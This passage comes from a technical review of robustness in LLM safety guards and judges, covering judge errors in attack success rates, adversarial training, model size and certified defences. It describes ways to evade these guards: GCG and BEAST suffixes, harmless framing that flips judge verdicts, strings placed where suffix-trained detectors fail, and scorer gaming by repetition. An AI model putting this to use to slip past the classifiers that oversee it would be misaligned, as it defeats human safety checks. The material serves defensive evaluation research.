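| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

If all these answers had come from one attack, its reported success rate could have ranged from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Gao did not tune the instructions, and larger models may do better, but their judgments also differ. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o classified 12.1% of 190 conversation turns as compliance with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 classified 4.7% that way.

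The relation between the two rates is

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

Gao recommends multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 44%, close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5 7B, it makes the estimate slightly worse, because that judge's main error is missing harm. Precision also changes with the share of harmful answers. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers, so if a defence stopped every attack, the measured attack success rate would still be about 16%.

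Repeated attempts make false positives more damaging. Many evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs. With a false positive rate of 2% and independent errors, 100 harmless outputs would produce at least one false success 87% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case where the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for precision. It recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

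Judges are also vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Gao placed harmless framing around harmful answers without changing the answers themselves. This reversed 57% to 100% of the general models' correct verdicts but only 3.4% of the classifier's. GCG then reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts by the classifier, using less than a hundredth of the original search budget. Two people checked 80 of the altered answers from these tests and found all of them still harmful.

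An automated attack that uses a judge's score as feedback can exploit such weaknesses even if nobody designed it to. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, the attacking model could choose the phrase the target was supposed to output. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised the score but provided no information about the defence.

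Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand. This removes false successes but doesn't recover real ones that the scorer marked as failures. In their competition, people also reviewed submissions when participants appealed against the automatic result. These reviews probably corrected missed successes, since participants have little reason to appeal against a success.

Judges are unnecessary in tests where the correct label stays the same, such as those by Chi and colleagues and by Kanwat, and in agent tests where ordinary code checks what the agent did.

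## Whether larger guards and adversarial training help

A developer whose guard fails these tests can build the next version on a larger model or train it on attacks. Training can achieve less than it seems to, since Kanwat's trained guard caught nearly all the fixed forgeries but missed most texts from a new search.

### Why old attacks are not enough

Adversarial training generates attacks against a model during training and teaches it the correct label for each one. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, write it as a min-max problem. For a guard that reads text, let θ be the guard's weights, A the set of strings an attacker may add, and ℓ a loss that is high when the guard's score disagrees with the correct label y. Training then solves

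min over θ of { mean over (x, y) of [ max over a in A of ℓ(s_θ(x + a), y) ] }.

The inner loop handles the maximum by keeping the weights fixed and searching, for example with GCG, for the string that maximizes the guard's loss on each text. The outer loop then changes the weights to lower the loss on those strings. The inner loop has to search again after each change, because the new weights may have made the old strings ineffective and others effective.

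As in DataSentinel's min-max training, the inner search only approximates the maximum, so the guard trains on the worst strings a limited search finds.

Training on a fixed stock of old attacks leaves out the inner search and replaces A with a small subset S, usually gathered against another model or an earlier version of the guard. Because S is only part of A, the loss on S can fall almost to zero while the maximum over A stays high. Suppose 1,000 strings fool a guard and the stock contains 50 of them. Training might teach the guard to disregard added text in general, which would stop the other 950 too, or it might teach the guard only to recognise the 50. Finding out which it learned requires a new search against the trained guard.

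*WARD* (2026) trains an injection guard for web agents on both fixed and adaptive attacks. The guard first learns from a fixed set of attacks aimed at guards. An attacking program then writes injections until, for each platform or web address, it has ten that achieve the attacker's goal and get past the current guard. Reinforcement learning updates the guard on these injections, rewarding it for giving the right label and locating the injection.

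If only harmful prompts are disguised during training, a guard may learn that any unusual format is unsafe. *DARWIN* (2026) addresses this by disguising both harmless and harmful prompts when training a guard based on Qwen3Guard. For each prompt, the attacking program tries disguises until one makes the guard give the wrong label. Stopping there saves computation but may miss a disguise that fools the guard more badly.

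### Model size

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on size in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025, first released in 2024). They turned the ten open language models in the Pythia family into classifiers by replacing the output layer with a classification head and fine-tuning each model on 20,000 examples per task. The classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, a range that includes most published guards.

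They attacked each text separately with a ten-token GCG suffix. Their attack success rate is the share of correct verdicts that the attack overturned. There is no protected model behind the classifier, so the rate only measures changes in the classifier's verdicts. It also counts harmless texts that the attack pushed into the wrong class, such as an ordinary email labelled as spam, which someone trying to evade a guard would rarely want.

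For each of the six tasks, the table shows the lowest accuracy without an attack across repeated training runs. The last column shows whether extra compute helped the attacker less when the model was larger.

| Task | Question | Accuracy, smallest model | Accuracy, largest model | Smaller gain from extra compute on larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% | generally yes |
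| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% | generally yes |
| Helpful | Which of two conversations has the more helpful assistant? | 60.9% | 60.9% | generally yes |
| Harmless | Which of two conversations has the more harmless assistant? | 59.4% | 68.8% | generally yes |
| PasswordMatch | Do two passwords match? | 99.5% | 99.5% | little or no difference |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% | little or no difference |

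The Spam task is closest to a guard's situation, because the person who writes the text wants it to get past the filter. The Harmless task is closest in subject, because the classifier judges an assistant's answers for harm, but it compares two conversations, whereas a guard applies a policy to one. Even the largest Pythia model was right only about two thirds of the time on Harmless, so many of its correct verdicts were probably close calls that a weak attack could overturn. When Howe and colleagues compared model sizes, they used only two GCG iterations on Harmless, against ten on Spam.

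Larger classifiers were not reliably more robust. On IMDB, the attack flipped almost all of the smallest model's correct classifications and less than 20% of the largest model's. On Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. Howe and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful.

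The pattern was steadier among the chat versions of Qwen2.5, with GCG less often making larger models answer harmful questions they had refused before. Howe and colleagues suspect that this comes from these versions' safety training, because larger models learn more from each training example.

Young recommends considering smaller guards because they may generalise better. The ten-guard comparison gives little support for this after adjusting for the different shares of harmless prompts. It included two sizes each of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. In both families, the larger guard's accuracy on harmful prompts fell less from the public prompts to the new ones. On the new prompts, the smaller Llama Guard was far more accurate than the larger one, while the two ShieldGemmas were almost equal.

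### What more compute buys the attacker

The attacker's side of the study gave clearer results than model size. With ρ for the share of verdicts overturned and κ for the compute spent on the attack, Howe and colleagues fitted lines of the form

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log₁₀ κ + b.

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the odds of success by 10ᵃ. If a were 1, an attack that overturned 1% of verdicts would overturn about 9% with ten times the compute and about half with a hundred times. An attack that rarely succeeds at a small budget may therefore succeed much more often at a larger one, and results from a single budget can't show whether it will.

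Larger Pythia models also took more iterations to fool, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Each iteration takes more compute on a larger model, so total compute rose with size in both families.

### What adversarial training changed

In each round of training, Howe and colleagues ran attacks against the current model on 200 examples and added the attacked examples to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data, sampling recent and difficult attacks more often. They increased the attack searches from 8 to 64 iterations during training because the model became too hard to fool with short searches. They saved the model after each round and later ran new attacks against the saved versions, so the attacks in the final test were adapted to the hardened model.

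On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the share of verdicts that attacks overturned from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more compute in total.

Adversarial training used little compute compared with pretraining. On Spam, an attack using 0.0001% of a model's pretraining compute overturned half of the verdicts before adversarial training, and less than 10% after adversarial training that used 0.001%. The training therefore took only about ten times as much compute as an attack on one email. The developer needs to train the model only once, while an attacker who optimises each text separately needs more compute for every text. Howe and colleagues did not test a universal suffix, which an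 attacker could optimise once and reuse on many texts.

Even the longest attacks used to test the trained models tried only about 16,000 candidates per text, roughly a sixteenth of the original GCG budget. The low success rates hold at that budget, but success kept rising smoothly with compute against the trained models too.

Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models on attacks not used in training. One of these, BEAST, builds a suffix from tokens that are likely under a separate language model.

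| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix, up to 64 iterations | GCG suffix, 128 iterations | protection carried over at every size |
| GCG suffix | BEAST suffix | protection carried over at every size |
| GCG suffix | GCG string nine tenths of the way through the text | larger models kept most of their protection; smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
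| GCG suffix | GCG string at the start | no size was reliably protected |
| Random tokens | GCG suffix | overturned verdicts fell from over 95% to under 75% on small models; large models gained less |

The result for BEAST is useful because the attack would be hard to detect with a perplexity filter. The highest perplexity of any ten-token window rose in only two of 21 attacked texts.

The failure with strings at the start of the input matters more for injection detectors, since an attacker can plant text anywhere in a web page. A detector trained only on suffixes could look robust in a suffix test and still fail on the same kind of string in another position. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once per model because of the compute it required, but models of every size they tested had the problem.

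### Whether attack or defence gains more

Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs to overturn 2% of verdicts after different amounts of adversarial training. For every model size, doubling the training compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If the slope on logarithmic axes were 0.6, for example, ten times as much training would multiply the attacker's compute by only about four. The defender did even worse when the attack or the position of the adversarial string was one that training had not included.

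Howe and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage at the model sizes they studied. At a given level of training compute, however, larger models took more compute to attack. If that trend continues, defenders could gain the advantage with large enough models. This is less hopeful for guards than for chat models, because a guard has to check every message and operators therefore want it to be small. Most published guards fall within the range of sizes where attackers had the advantage.

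Finding training examples with GCG takes a lot of compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that training methods that directly alter a model's internal vectors could shift the comparison in the defender's favour.

### Safety classifiers trained on random suffixes

In *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023) made an early attempt to harden a safety classifier. They trained Adversarial Prompt Shield, a 66-million-parameter encoder, on dialogues with random words and punctuation added at the end. They did not optimise these suffixes, so training needed no inner search.

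The classifier was tested on harmful AdvBench requests with GCG suffixes optimised against three chat models. The table shows how often the attacks both passed the classifier and got an answer without a refusal. It compares the classifier trained on suffixes of 20 random words and punctuation marks with the same classifier trained without them.

| Chat model | No classifier | Trained without random suffixes | Trained with random suffixes |
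|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 90.8% | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| Falcon 7B | 88.7% | 51.7% | 28.0% |
| Guanaco 7B | 61.3% | 43.5% | 24.8% |

Adversarial training lowered the classifier's average F1 score on seven unmodified test sets only slightly, from 77.1 to 75.0, but its score on plain AdvBench requests fell from 92.2 to 79.6. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so false positives are impossible and these scores correspond to miss rates of about 14% and 34%. The hardened classifier missed between 32% and 44% of the attacks that worked on the chat models, about the same share as it missed among plain requests. Training had removed most of the suffixes' effect but had made the classifier worse at recognising the requests themselves.

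These attacks were transferred, because the searches never used the classifier's output. An adaptive test might have found something similar to Howe and colleagues' result for random tokens, where such training gave their small classifiers some protection but GCG still overturned most of the classifiers' verdicts.

### Training on shifted vectors

Altinisik and colleagues' method, SMAAT, searches over vectors inside the network instead of over tokens. It shifts the encoder's last-layer vector by up to a fixed distance in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the classifier to still give the correct label. The gradient doesn't have to pass back through the whole network, so training takes a quarter to a third as long as standard adversarial training.

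They chose the last layer because, in an encoder, the vectors it produces for ordinary texts occupy few of the possible directions. A shift there therefore usually produces a vector unlike that of any ordinary text, and they argue that training on such vectors improves robustness more. In models that generate text, such as the one behind Llama Guard, the corresponding layer is the first, so the method becomes standard adversarial training and saves no computation.

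Three encoders were trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then tested with GCG on the actual text. The table compares standard training with SMAAT. HH-RLHF is a collection of conversations Anthropic published for training assistants.

| Test set | Encoder | Accuracy without attack, standard | Accuracy without attack, SMAAT | Harmful prompts caught under attack, standard | Harmful prompts caught under attack, SMAAT |
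|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | BERT | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AdvBench | RoBERTa | 100% | 100% | 0% | 99.2% |
| AdvBench | DistilBERT | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0% | 97.5% |
| HH-RLHF | BERT | 95.4% | 95.4% | 26.4% | 51.6% |
| HH-RLHF | RoBERTa | 94.8% | 94.8% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| HH-RLHF | DistilBERT | 98.7% | 98.5% | 6.5% | 39.5% |

This test was much stronger than the one for Adversarial Prompt Shield. Altinisik and colleagues optimised a new 20-token suffix for "every individual prompt and model". This probably means they ran a new attack on each hardened classifier, although "model" could refer only to the three kinds of encoder. Each search tried 5,000 candidates, about a fiftieth as many as the original GCG attack.

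The AdvBench results are less impressive than they look because the classification task was very easy. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, and the standard encoders made almost no errors without an attack. On the larger and more varied HH-RLHF set, BERT still missed nearly half of the harmful prompts under attack, and DistilBERT missed about 60%. Altinisik and colleagues do not explain why RoBERTa did so much better. They also did not test these classifiers against longer searches or attacks that reword the request.

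### Adapters for Llama Guard

Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, hardened two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard without changing their weights. They added small trainable networks called adapters, which correct the vectors that pass through the guard. With x for the original vector and Δ(x) for the adapter's output, the corrected vector is

x̃ = x + γΔ(x).

The factor γ starts at or very near zero, so the guard initially behaves as it did before, and training sets the size of the correction. The adapters increase the number of parameters by less than 0.1% and the running time by about 2%.

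Lv and colleagues trained the adapters on 300 unmodified examples and 300 attacked ones with added suffixes, replaced words or rewritten sentences. They then tested the guards on twelve attacks. The table shows results for Llama Guard 3, with 100 examples per attack and data set.

| Data set | Accuracy under GCG, before | Accuracy under GCG, after | Average of all twelve attacks, before | Average of all twelve attacks, after | No attack, after |
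|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 18% | 98% | 3% | 94% | 92% |
| XSTest | 12% | 90% | 2% | 92% | 92% |
| AdvBench | 25% | 100% | 22% | 87% | 92% |

The adapters lowered accuracy without an attack from 100% to 92%. The starting figure was 100% partly because Lv and colleagues accepted a label only if Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human check agreed, which removed the texts that Llama Guard 3 gets wrong. The loss could be larger or smaller on a more varied set of ordinary inputs.

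Lv and colleagues do not report running the twelve attacks again on the hardened guards. If they reused texts optimised against the original guards, the results show only that the adapters stop those texts. The training examples came from the same three data sets as the test, and they report no separate false positive rate. A guard that had learned to label any strange text as unsafe could score well on attacked harmful prompts and still be useless for messages with typos or code. Lv and colleagues could have checked this by adding the same kinds of noise to harmless texts, as *DARWIN* does in training.

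Even without an adaptive attacker, protection was weakest against rewritten sentences. On AdvBench, accuracy under the two attacks that generate new sentences was 73% and 66%. This is worrying because attackers who use language models also reword whole sentences.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that covers every string in a stated set. Erase-and-check, which reruns a guard after removing tokens from the end of a prompt, has such a certificate. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) points out that calculating this guarantee requires no attacks, because the guard's accuracy on plain harmful prompts is the guaranteed minimum for attacked prompts in the set.

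With erase-and-check, for example, Llama Guard 3 Vision would have missed at most 4% of the text prompts in Meta's GCG test instead of 72%. This assumes that the suffixes were no longer than the chosen maximum and that erasing them restored the original tokens. But the procedure can't improve a weak guard. If a guard catches a third of some type of harmful prompt, its certificate covers only that third.

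The guarantee for harmful prompts does not depend on the maximum length, but a larger maximum requires more computation and causes more false alarms. Covering a 20-token suffix takes 21 checks. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the guard would flag 19% of harmless prompts. The true figure would probably be lower because the shortened prompts resemble one another, but shortening can also remove the context that made a prompt harmless.

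The number of checks grows much faster when the attacker can place tokens in more positions. The guard would need 2,211 checks to cover a single block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 120-token text, and more than 10²² to cover 20 tokens scattered through it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* also describes three variants, RandEC, GreedyEC and GradEC, but it reports their measured accuracy on attacks and gives no certificate for them.

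### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing instead classifies several randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. If nearly all copies get the same label, a statistical bound shows that a limited change to the text could not have reversed the vote. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of such guarantees, notes that at the usual 95% confidence level, even a unanimous vote needs at least six copies to support a guarantee. With five, the lower bound on the majority label's true share is 48%, which is too low to establish a majority.

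The kind of noise determines how long a suffix the certificate can cover. Suppose the software hides each token with probability β. It hides all d tokens of a suffix with probability βᵈ, and only then does the copy contain no trace of the attack. If the guard flags altered copies of the original text with probability p, the proof guarantees that it flags copies of the attacked text with a probability of at least

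p − (1 − βᵈ).

Even with p = 1 and nine tenths of the tokens hidden, the guarantee for a 20-token suffix is only 12%. Hiding that many tokens would also remove most of the request, so p would be well below 1. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) therefore replaces tokens with random ones, which gives stronger certificates for suffixes. The calculation takes little time compared with running the model on all the copies.

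Some guarantees also depend on how existing attacks behave. SmoothLLM protects a chat model by changing random characters in copies of a prompt and taking a vote on the answers. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) certifies this defense by assuming that an attack rarely works once k characters have changed. The assumption fits GCG suffixes, which usually stop working after a few changes. PAIR prompts read like normal text and survive more changes, so the same level of protection requires changing more characters or running more copies.

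Developers have to use attacks they already have to estimate how easily character changes break an attack string. If an attacker optimises a string to survive those changes, the assumption that it is fragile fails and the certificate no longer applies. *Breaking the Assumptions* tests defences such as SmoothLLM and erase-and-check against attacks that work through the meaning of a request, which need neither a fragile string nor a separate block at the end of the prompt.
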